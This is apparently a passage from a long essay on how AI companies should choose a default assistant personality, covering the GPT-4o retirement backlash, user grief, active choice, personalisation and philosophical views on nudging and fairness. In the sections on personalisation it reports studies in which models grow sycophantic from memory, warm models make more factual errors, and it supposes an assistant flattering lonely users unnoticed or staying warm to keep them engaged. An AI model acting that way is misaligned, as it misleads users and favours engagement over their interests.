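On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that these users could now choose the Friendly preset or raise the warmth. Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users 15 days' notice, and four months later it gave 90 days' notice to users of the reasoning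 model o3. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The second protest was larger. Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini. Posting was highest around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its replies, and 29 per cent users' rights. Some people called GPT-4o an accessibility aid that supported them through chronic illness, disability or neurodivergence, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. If they were right, some people lost far more than a tone they preferred.

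The posts came from 6,270 accounts. More than 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day in January, so even if every account belonged to one of them, fewer than 1% posted. The rest may have cared less, or they may have been equally upset and said nothing in public.

It is harder to establish whether these users had lost what they thought they had. In Keeman and Keeman's study, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and they concluded that empathy had not changed. But their system prompt told every model to "Be warm", which could have hidden a difference between the defaults. All the scores were also close to the top of the scale, and the platform used for scoring appears to be the researchers' own. A user could reasonably miss GPT-4o's phrasing even if its successor scored the same on a clinical checklist.

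### Grief after an update

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has studied how people react when a company changes an AI they feel close to. He and his colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also applied to adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share in the ChatGPT forums rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20 per cent of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss,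 and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT ones, also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The stronger reaction to Replika makes sense, since the company sells companionship. Harvard's D3, a research institute, describes another study De Freitas discusses, in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Most people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets would presumably react less strongly.

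These figures are shares of posts, not of people. Heavy users post more, and a user who is content with an update may not post at all. De Freitas points out that the words are not clinical assessments, and he expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average person. The comparison also does not show how long the distress lasted beyond a month.

Some of the harm may come from how companies make the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people whose AI relationships end through an update or a shutdown get no closure, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model.

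### Moving the cost from one group to another

Even trivial habits can produce the same swing. In September 2026, users complained on Reddit that ChatGPT was opening nearly every reply with their first name. OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, other users complained that it no longer used their names unless they asked, and one reported six conversations in which it never did. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* on 8 December that OpenAI was introducing a fix and that an employee, Justin Bleuel, had admitted the company "overcorrected".

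Neither set of complaints shows how many people minded. People who liked hearing their name in September had no reason to post until the assistant stopped using it. A better frequency might satisfy more people, but some users will never want to hear their name and others will want to hear it often, so one of these groups will always have to ask for a change.

For a case with higher stakes, suppose the company has shipped a default warmth of 8 to the 100 users for some time, and each user's ideal has moved halfway towards it, as in the earlier example about familiarity. The company then lowers the default to 4.2, and nobody switches.

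| Users, by their original ideal | Loss at 8 | Loss just after the cut to 4.2 | Loss once tastes adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty who wanted 2 | 540 | 38 | 73 |
| Twenty who wanted 5 | 45 | 106 | 3 |
| Twenty who wanted 10 | 20 | 461 | 168 |
| All | 605 | 605 | 244 |

On the day of the change, the total loss stays the same. Most of the loss disappears for the sixty coolest users, who had been putting up with too much warmth, but it jumps from 1 to 23 for each of the twenty warmest users. Those twenty have good reason to complain, and hardly anyone posts to say that a mild annoyance has stopped. The company would hear that its change was a disaster, even though more users gained than lost.

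If tastes then move towards the new default as they did towards the old one, the total falls to 244. The warmest users are still about 7 points each worse off than before. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gives some support for this adjustment, because people's ratings of the cooler versions rose as they used them. But it didn't test people who had grown attached to a warm version and then lost it.

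### Whether attachment is a reason to keep a default

Some of GPT-4o's defenders argued that their relationship with the model was a reason to keep it. Their loss is real, and a company should count it. But new users have no such relationship to lose, so that loss doesn't justify giving them the same default. A hundred new users, whose tastes the default has not yet shifted, would together lose 2,420 at a default warmth of 8 and 976 at 4.2.

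Users also grow attached to whatever default a company ships, so attachment alone doesn't justify keeping one. It would have justified a cold default equally well if the company had started with that and people had grown fond of it. Delaying the change makes the problem worse, because each month more users become attached to the wrong manner and will suffer when it goes.

The table leaves out grief, which comes from the change itself, not from the distance between the new default and what someone wants. Suppose grief adds a one-off loss of 50 for each of the twenty users who want the most warmth, or 1,000 in all, and the other losses recur every month. Once tastes have adjusted, existing users together lose 361 less each month than they did with the default at 8, which would offset the grief in about three months. New users would shorten that time. This calculation lets small benefits to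 many users outweigh serious distress for a few. Some people would reject that, particularly when those in distress are writing about suicide.

A company can avoid much of that conflict by giving new users the better default and letting existing users keep the old manner, at least for a while, as OpenAI did when it left GPT-5 available to subscribers for three months. Keeping an old model running costs money, but the company may need only a preset to preserve the old style, if the new model can reproduce it well enough for the people who miss it.

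This works less well when the old default harms the people who like it. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Letting such users keep the old default indefinitely would spare them grief but prolong their dependence. A gradual change with plenty of warning seems better for them than a sudden removal or a permanent exemption, though no trial appears to have compared the three.

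Existing users' attachment to the current default matters most when the proposed default is only slightly better. The gain to new users may then be too small to justify disrupting existing users, and each further adjustment disrupts people again.

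## Asking users to choose, or fitting the default to each

A company can avoid giving every new user the same personality by asking each user to choose one, or by predicting what each would like and setting a personalised default. Asking users to choose, known as active choice, has the longer record, because employers have tried it with savers and regulators have tried it with people setting up phones.

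### Active choice in a workplace

Carroll and colleagues' model favours active choice when tastes vary widely and people procrastinate. They also studied a large American financial services firm that had used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, the firm gave new staff a form asking whether they wanted to join its pension plan, and told them to return it within 30 days. The form came with papers that staff were legally required to complete, and the human resources department reminded anyone who forgot. The firm then replaced the form with a phone number that new staff could call to join.

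Three months after starting, 69 per cent of staff who had to answer had joined the savings plan, compared with 41 per cent of those who had to call. The group that had to call took 30 months to reach 69 per cent. The gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so the form mainly made people decide sooner. Those who had to answer chose savings rates close to those that similar staff in the other group had reached after 30 months, so the deadline doesn't seem to have made them careless.

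Requiring employees to answer raised pension balances relative to pay in the lower half of the distribution, but made almost no difference at the top. Asking users about an assistant's personality might work the same way, since those with strong views would probably find the setting anyway.

The firm changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive, which would have narrowed the gap. But they couldn't separate the effect of requiring an answer from that of moving from paper to phone.

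About 5 per cent of new staff never returned the form. The firm treated their silence as a decision not to join, though it didn't publicise this.

### Browser choice screens

European regulators have made Microsoft, Google and Apple show "choice screens", which ask people to pick a web browser or search engine. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, found that these screens barely affected the dominant products. Microsoft's screen, introduced in 2010, reduced Internet Explorer's market share by about 2 per cent. The screens required by the EU's Digital Markets Act from March 2024 reduced Google's share of searches by less than 1 per cent and Chrome's share of the browser market by less than 2.5 per cent. Google lost more than 10 percentage points in Russia, but the authorities there also ended its exclusive deals with phone makers, and the screen offered well-known local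 rivals.

The same EU law had a large effect on Firefox, a much smaller browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox's daily use in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From the fifteenth month onwards, use was 113 per cent higher on Apple's mobile devices than it would have been without the law, and 12 per cent higher on Android. Far fewer Android users saw the choice screen, because Android mostly showed it on new or reset devices, while Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari.

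These findings are compatible, because doubling a browser's share from 1% to 2% takes at most one percentage point from the dominant browser. Most people kept a familiar product when asked, but a few chose something they might never have looked for. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that women make up a larger share of those who pick Firefox on Apple's screen than of those who download it unprompted. This suggests that asking people to choose reaches some who wouldn't have changed the default themselves. Mozilla makes Firefox, supplied the usage data and employs two of the researchers.

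### A sign-up question about personality

A new user asked at sign-up to choose a Friendly, Balanced or Direct assistant may never have compared two conversational styles, whereas people choosing a browser have usually heard of several. The search engine experiment showed that asking people to choose is a poor substitute for having them try the alternative.

Users who choose on a first impression may also favour warmth too much, since the warmer versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their lead over the month. Sample replies would help, especially to questions the user wants answered, but they can't show how a manner feels after a month.

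Asking later may instead bias users towards the default. In *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023), 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. When the choice screen appeared during set-up, 11 per cent chose the device's pre-set browser, compared with 19 per cent when it appeared only after they had clicked on that browser. If one click can have that effect, a week with the default personality could have a much larger one. A company could instead let new users try two personalities for a few days each, in random order, and then ask them to choose.

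The order of the options matters too. Moving the pre-set browser from first to fourth place reduced its share by 6 percentage points. A company can shuffle the list so that no option benefits overall, but some users will still pick whatever they see first.

Wording probably matters more when users choose a personality than when they choose a browser, because new users have little besides the label to judge by. "Direct" and "Cold" could describe the same replies. ChatGPT's menu has one preset with a flattering name, Candid, and another with an unflattering name, Cynical.

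People seem to like being asked. In the simulation, which Mozilla also commissioned, 98 per cent preferred to see a choice screen, and the screens didn't significantly lengthen set-up. Just over half of those who got a pre-set browser expected to change it, while 98 per cent of those who chose for themselves expected to keep their choice. These were only expectations, and the evidence on procrastination suggests that many in the first group would never have changed it.

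Some users will want to skip the question, since someone who has just opened a chatbot to ask about a rash may not care about its personality. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one is itself paternalistic, which is a good argument for a skip button. He uses the term "simplified active choosing" for designs like this, which ask people to choose but let them take a default instead.

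The company must then choose a default for people who skip the question, and the most popular answer can be a poor one. In the running example of 100 users, the most popular answer would be a warmth of 2. If 34 per cent of each group skip and never change the setting, their total loss is 496 at a warmth of 2 and 332 at the average of 4.2. People who skip may also have different tastes from people who answer. The company could check this by letting a random sample of them try other settings later.

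### Predicting what people would choose

In *Deciding by Default*, Sunstein (2013) compares the effort of making decisions with the harm from getting them wrong. He favours active choice where people like choosing, can learn from it and differ in relevant ways. But he points out that companies and governments can increasingly give each person a different default, which reduces the harm from a single default without making anyone choose.

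Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, proposed a way to fit default contract terms to each person. The state would pay a million Americans, whom they call "guinea pigs", to study the possible terms carefully and choose among them. Everyone else would get the terms chosen by the guinea pigs most like them in personality, demographic traits and behaviour. People could see and correct the profile that determined their terms.

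An AI company could pay a few thousand people to use several personalities for a month each and say which they preferred. It could then give each new user the personality preferred by panel members who write in a similar way and ask about similar things. The panel members would have tried the alternatives, which new users haven't, but the company would still have to match people well.

Matching the default to each of the 100 users helps only if the company's guesses are accurate enough. If everyone gets 4.2 and nobody switches, the average loss is 9.76, the variance of their tastes. Using a well-calibrated prediction that explains a fifth of the variance removes a fifth of this loss. But if the company's guesses typically miss by more than 3.1 points, the square root of 9.76, users would be better off if everyone got 4.2.

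### Learning from the conversation

An assistant could also learn a user's taste as it goes. It would begin at the average, look for signs of the warmth the user wants, move part of the way towards that level and check whether the user objects. A standard statistical rule for how far to move is

estimate = 4.2 + *k* × (average reading − 4.2), with *k* = 9.76 / (9.76 + *s*/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of messages, and *s* is the variance of the error in judging someone's taste from one message. If *s* is 40, a user whose messages suggest a warmth of 10 would get 5.3 after one message and 8.3 after ten.

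The rule works only if the errors tend to cancel out, and some won't. People who type short, blunt messages may still want gentle answers, and an assistant that copied their manner would make the same mistake every time. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with an introverted model. An explicit correction, such as "stop apologising", is better evidence of what a user wants than the user's own style. A lack of corrections is only weak evidence that the assistant guessed right, because passive users won't correct a wrong guess.

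OpenAI's research suggests that much of the variation in what users want is between tasks. Simo writes that some ChatGPT users want very direct, neutral replies and others want empathy and conversation, but most want both. She says they want a single assistant rather than several personas, one that is more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct when searching or writing copy. She gives no figures and was promoting a new model, but the academic studies described earlier also found that preferences depend on the task.

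Adapting to the task and adapting to the person can lead to opposite replies. If a user asks terse questions about a database all week and then writes that their father has had a stroke, an assistant that adapts to the task would become gentler. One that has learned that this user likes brevity might answer with three bullet points. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a memory system that carried preferences about work into personal matters.

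Adapting to the task doesn't require a stored profile, and outsiders can test the rule by sending the same message from different accounts. But the rule can't serve two people who want different things from the same question, such as one who wants comfort after a diagnosis and another who wants survival rates. It would also make the assistant warmer when users are sad. Of the emotions Ibrahim and colleagues tested, sadness led to the most extra factual errors in their warm models.

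### Stereotypes and privacy

A company that knows little about a new user may rely on group averages. Suppose the 100 users live in two countries, and the company sets a separate default for each country.

| Country | Want 2 | Want 5 | Want 10 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 5 | 3.1 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5.3 |

If nobody switches, the total loss falls from 976 to 855, but 30 users get a worse default than before. Each of the 20 people in country B who want a cool assistant now loses 10.9 instead of 4.8 because of what others in their country prefer.

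Porat and Strahilevitz reply to objections of this kind that every default relies on statistics about a group, and that more detailed information makes the predictions better. That is true, but accuracy isn't the only consideration. They discuss Sunstein's example of married women's surnames. Most American women take their husband's name, so the law could presume that they want to unless they object. Sunstein rejects this default as discriminatory, although it would usually be right. A company that made its assistant softer with women would face the same objection, even if women on average preferred it.

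Better predictions about each user require more personal information, such as how someone writes when they are upset. Simo says many paying subscribers consider better memory one of ChatGPT's most valuable features, while some people turn memory off and delete every chat. Letting users see and correct their profiles, as Porat and Strahilevitz suggest, would help the users who check them.

Personalisation also makes abuse harder to detect. Porat and Strahilevitz concede that outsiders can easily spot a firm charging some customers more when everyone has the same terms, but not when each customer's terms differ. Similarly, if a company's assistant flattered only its loneliest users, reviewers testing it from new accounts might never notice.

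### Whether personalisation increases sycophancy

Simo warns against personalisation that only tells people what they want to hear. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her. Eder and colleagues found that people valued agreement more than a matching personality, so an assistant that learns from a user's reactions could become that agreeable without anyone asking it to.

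Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models generally agreed with users more when given this material. Memory profiles, which summarise information about the user, had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable even when given synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so information about the user can't explain the whole effect.

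*PersistBench* (2026) tested how 18 models used stored memories. The median failure rate was 97 per cent in cases where a memory could encourage the model to reinforce the user's biases, and 53 per cent in cases where the model should have ignored a memory from another part of the user's life. The test cases were designed to expose these failures, so ordinary users would meet them less often. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

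Neither experiment isolated preferences about tone. Remembering that a user likes informal replies seems less dangerous than remembering that they believe their boss is persecuting them. A company could therefore personalise length, formality and warmth but not the assistant's judgments. Porat and Strahilevitz accept a similar limit for terms that protect fundamental values. People might lose those terms only by giving them up explicitly, never because a statistical model predicts that they would. OpenAI's rule on objectivity already works this way.

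Limiting personalization to tone can be hard to enforce. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models with the aim of changing only their tone, the models' answers also became less accurate.

### Several voices at once

An assistant could also show several personalities at once. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, with a mock-up that gives the user replies from a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. They argue that the usual chatbot's single confident voice discourages people from thinking for themselves and hides disagreement, and that several voices would make users compare arguments.

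This would reach some people a menu can't, because a passive user never opens the list of presets but would see four replies without doing anything. They might not read all four, though. Ghosh and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not test their design on users, and they acknowledge that the extra mental effort could tire people or put them off. Users who choose their own voices might also invite only the disagreement they find comfortable.

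The proposal suits contested questions better than differences in manner. Ghosh and colleagues warn that voices differing only in tone or phrasing could reinforce what the user already believes. Showing a warm and a blunt version of every answer would also make users read more each time, whereas they would answer a sign-up question only once.

Someone still has to decide which voices appear and in what order. That choice could be influential. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. One layout they consider has a main voice, with dissenting voices available on request, so users who never ask would see only the main one.

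### Choosing the fallback

All these designs need a fallback personality, but they differ in who gets it. With a sign-up question, the fallback applies to people who skip it, so the company should fit the fallback to their tastes alone. With a system that learns from conversation, everyone starts with the fallback. In the example above, the fallback still has about 80 per cent of the weight after the first message, and it keeps all the weight for anyone whose messages reveal nothing about their taste.

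People who refuse personalisation need a fallback personality for as long as they use the assistant. If they tend to be more private or more suspicious of friendly software than other users, a personality based on everyone else's average taste may suit them badly, and the company will have little data to check.

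## Whose preferences the default should serve

Even if a company asks users what they want or tries to predict it, it ends up choosing a personality for some people who haven't said. The Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system could follow: people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have under ideal conditions, their interests, or moral values. Instructions can't determine a default personality, because it applies only when nobody has given any. The others can lead to different defaults.

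Suppose a company must choose between a warm default and a plain one. When a user writes about a quarrel with her sister, the warm assistant starts with sympathy and tends to take her side, while the plain one answers her question directly and even-handedly. Of every 100 users, 70 find the warmth tiresome and 30 find it comforting. Five of those 30 also make worse decisions because of it, such as refusing to apologise when they should. The invented scores below compare how users fare under each default, assuming for now that nobody switches.

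| Users | Number | Effect of the warm default on each |
|---|---|---|
| Irritated | 70 | −1 |
| Comforted | 25 | +5 |
| Comforted but misled | 5 | −15 (comfort +5, bad decision −20) |

### What most users like

The plain default would win a vote 70 to 30. Voting counts every user equally and doesn't require the company to claim that it knows what is good for anyone. But it ignores how strongly people feel, and it excludes the sister.

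The company also has to decide whether to ask users what they want for themselves or what they think new users should get. A user who finds warmth irritating and can easily turn it off might want plain replies for himself but think the default should be warm, because some lonely users would never find the setting. Users' ratings of replies show only what they like for themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, acknowledges a similar gap in the evidence on nudges. Strong majorities in several countries approve of nudges towards healthy living, but people can approve of a nudge in general without wanting to be nudged themselves.

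Majority taste is a better guide to an assistant's manner than to its moral advice. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of aligning models: crowdsourcing people's views, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on a written constitution. They argue that none of these can justify a model's answers, or make them politically legitimate, where reasonable people disagree about morality. Few people have moral objections to an assistant that opens with "I'm sorry to hear that", but whether it should encourage someone to forgive her sister is a moral question, and an answer isn't right just because most users prefer it.

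### What users would choose if informed

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein wrote that people who design choices should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". They had in mind the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information and complete self-control.

This works best for people who already know what they want. Sunstein's example is a professor who means to join her university's pension plan, never gets round to it, and is pleased when the university enrols her. The 70 irritated users are in a similar position because a plain default gives them what they would pick anyway.

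Other people want one thing and keep doing another, like the smoker in Sunstein's paper who is glad when the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets make him quit. A user might enjoy hearing that a quarrel is her sister's fault but know that she would handle it better with a franker adviser. Robert Sugden, the economist Sunstein was answering, doubted that people often admit to such problems. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed they had some issue with self-control. His question mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving, so it isn't clear how many people would admit to a similar problem with a sympathetic chatbot.

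The hardest cases involve people whose preference comes from the default itself. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is happy with her health insurance when it defaults to a cheap, basic plan. In a parallel world, she starts with an expensive, comprehensive plan and is happy with that too. A new user with no opinion about an assistant's warmth could likewise come to like whichever default they get. Sunstein concedes that Mary's own judgement can't settle which default to give her, though it would rule out any she disliked afterwards. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose. He also admits to some discomfort that a default could pass the test of people's own judgement by changing what they want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

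Sugden thinks this concedes too much. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sugden's reply about another of Sunstein's characters, a patient who is content with whichever treatment his doctor recommends. Sugden argues that if being content afterwards is enough, any nudge that changes the patient's decision makes him better off by his own judgement. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one.

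A deeper objection is that there may be no true preference to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the students who had the mug and $3.12 for the others. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

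Better reasoning might not settle which option a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not determine which is better for him overall, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it.

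Like SuperReasoner, a user comforted by a warm assistant might know everything about its benefits and risks and still choose whichever manner she was used to. Her informed choice was supposed to determine the default, but it would then depend on the default.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of corrected preferences without assuming that a perfectly rational person is hidden inside each of us. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, not how they reasoned their way to them. But a consistent liking for warmth and a consistent liking for plainness can each meet that standard, so it doesn't settle which default to choose. Hausman (2022), who had recommended correcting preferences in a 2012 book, argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that using corrected preferences as the standard conflicts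 with behavioural economists' own finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made one, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Similarly, if two assistants have the same manner and one gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, it's safe to assume that users would want that one. Warmth is more like the choice between cake and fruit, where neither option is clearly a mistake.

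A trial of both manners in random order, like the one suggested earlier for new users, would also show how many people have a firm preference. Suppose 80 per cent of those who start with plain choose plain, and 60 per cent of those who start with warm choose plain. If starting with a manner never puts people off it, about 60 per cent firmly prefer plain, 20 per cent firmly prefer warm, and 20 per cent choose whichever came first. Infante and colleagues' objection would then apply only to the last group.

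This approach considers one person at a time, so even when every user has a firm preference, the company still needs a way to choose between groups that disagree. In the quarrel example, the 70 irritated users would choose plain and the 25 who are only comforted would choose warm. The five misled users would probably choose plain if they knew what would happen to them.

### Users' welfare and the charge of paternalism

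The company could instead choose the default that does users the most good, whatever they prefer. In his 2012 book, Hausman argued that getting what you prefer doesn't in itself make your life go better, but that preferences are usually good evidence of what will, because most people have sensible beliefs about what benefits them. The evidence becomes unreliable when those beliefs are false, as when a misled user likes the warm assistant partly because she thinks it judges her quarrels fairly.

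The scores in the table add up to −20 for the warm default, so the plain one is better. If the warm default misled three users instead of five, its total would be +20 and it would be the better choice. The answer therefore depends on how many people the assistant misleads, which users' ratings can't measure.

Comfort is also hard to measure. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. A survey about how much the assistant comforts people may therefore exaggerate how much that comfort matters to them.

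Many people object to a company deciding what is good for its users. In 2010, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch argued that nudges can reduce people's autonomy, by which they meant people's control over their own evaluations and choices. Relying on someone's inertia bypasses that control, even if they remain free to choose otherwise, while persuading them with reasons leaves it intact. Gingerich (2015) quotes Hausman and Welch's view that attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. He also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's enthusiasm for nudges.

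An assistant's personality can raise this problem twice, because the default influences which personality people keep, and that personality may then influence their other decisions. If the assistant's sympathy makes a user more willing to accept a bad argument about her sister, it has bypassed her reasoning in the way Hausman and Welch describe. The evidence that tone alone does this is weak. Cheng and colleagues found no detectable effect of a warm style when the assistant's verdict stayed the same.

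In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that many, such as calorie labels, help people make their own decisions. He accepts that nudging is paternalistic, but usually about how people reach their goals, not which goals they have. His example is a satnav, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver pick the destination. A company that makes its assistant less warm because warmth was causing medical errors is helping users reach a goal they already have, since people asking about medicine want correct answers. If it does so because it thinks lonely people ought to find human friends, it is closer to choosing their goals for them.

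Sunstein and Thaler's best-known reply is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers will take more of whatever is there. An assistant also has to answer in some way. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the company to have no influence on users, but it doesn't show that the company has to be paternalistic. A cafeteria director could draw lots, put the cheapest dishes in front, or follow a customer vote. Her choice would still affect what people ate, but it would be paternalistic only if she made it for their own good.

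The reply also doesn't settle which default to choose. Sunstein and Thaler say that customers' true preferences don't formally exist, because what customers pick depends on the display. Yet they want the cafeteria director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Infante and colleagues point out that this works only if that judgement, once corrected, doesn't depend on the display, since otherwise the director has no settled judgement to follow.

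The fact that some influence is unavoidable also doesn't settle who should choose the default. The director in the story acts on her own authority and wants her customers to do well, whereas an AI company also earns money from people who keep using its assistant. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) includes the objection that planners have no systematic way to detect their own errors if ordinary people can't correct them. An AI company could let a representative panel of users choose the default, and some influence would still be unavoidable.

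### Priority for the people it affects most

Someone who thinks it is unfair for many small benefits to outweigh a few serious losses might give priority to those who would fare worst. Gabriel argues in an essay on justice and AI that in some settings AI systems must promote fair outcomes, which requires particular attention to how they affect the worst-off members of society.

In the quarrel example, it isn't obvious who is worst off. The misled users lose most from the warm default, which counts in favour of the plain one. But the people with the hardest lives may be among those the warm default comforts, such as someone housebound who talks to few other people. That person would lose less without the warmth than a misled user loses through a bad decision, but they may have much less to fall back on.

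The company could instead give priority to the people least able to change the setting. Beshears and colleagues recommended something similar for pensions. If the irritated users are mostly confident with software and the comforted ones aren't, this approach favours the warm default, because the irritated users can change it themselves. If the reverse is true, it favours the plain default. The misled users complicate this, because they don't want to switch even if they can.

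Giving absolute priority to the worst affected users also has implausible results. If one user in a million would be slightly more upset by plain replies than anyone would be by warm ones, the default would have to be warm even if everyone else preferred plain replies. Most people who favour priority would therefore give serious losses extra weight without letting them override everything else.

### A default nobody could reasonably reject

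The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from what we can justify to one another. In his view, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that to reject a principle reasonably, you have to compare your burden under it with the burdens that the alternatives would place on others, so disliking it isn't enough. If every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, a reasonable person withdraws the objection.

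People can object only on their own behalf, so they can't add their complaints together. Each of the 70 irritated users has a complaint of 1 against the warm default, and each comforted user has a complaint of 5 against the plain one. Between these two groups, the warm default wins, and it would still win with a million irritated users and one comforted user. But each misled user has a complaint of 15 against the warm default, so even one misled user is enough to make the plain default win.

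That assumes we judge complaints by how things turn out. When the company sets the default, nobody knows which of the 30 users who like warmth will be misled. Each has a five-in-six chance of gaining 5 and a one-in-six chance of losing 15, for an expected gain of about 1.7. That is more than the 1 that an irritated user loses, so the warm default is still defensible if we judge complaints by people's prospects instead.

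Many people will object to Scanlon's ban on adding up different people's complaints because they think a million irritated users ought to count for more than one comforted user. In *Justifiability to each person*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2003) objects instead that the ban ignores how well off people were to begin with. Suppose a happy, busy user would gain 5 from one default, and a thousand isolated users would each gain 4 from the other. If we compare only the size of these gains, one pair at a time, we choose the default that favours the happy user. Parfit's criticism suggests that a company worried about its loneliest users should be wary of this method, even though it seems designed to protect individuals.

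Scanlon's approach does have an advantage that the scores in the table don't measure. It lets people object to how a principle treats them, as well as to any harm it does them. The encyclopedia's example is a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. Others could reasonably reject it even if they would prefer that nobody walk there. Likewise, a user could object to a personality that a company chose in order to keep lonely people talking, even if it had done that user no measurable harm.

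Gabriel (2025) applies a related idea to AI in *A Matter of Principle?*, which is based on a paper he wrote with fellow Google researcher Geoff Keeling. They reject two common accounts of alignment: that AI should follow human intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

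*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which includes people who never use the assistant. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of these parties over another. An assistant that helps a user feel blameless at her sister's expense favours the user over other people. If it is warm mainly to keep her using it longer, it favours the developer over the user.

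Two equally fair panels might choose different defaults, and Gabriel's view seems to imply that either choice could be legitimate. That is easier to accept for tone than for accuracy, since few people would want a panel to vote on how often an assistant may be wrong about medicine.

A fair process may also fail to produce agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests following norms that people would agree on if they bargained. A company could work out these norms without asking anyone, but then it would again be deciding a question in which it has a stake.

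### Defaults meant to make someone speak up

So far, the aim has been to find a default that suits the people who keep it. Courts usually take a similar approach when a contract leaves something out, filling the gap with what most parties would have wanted. In a 1989 article, the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some defaults should instead be "penalty defaults", terms that at least one party would dislike enough to raise the subject before signing.

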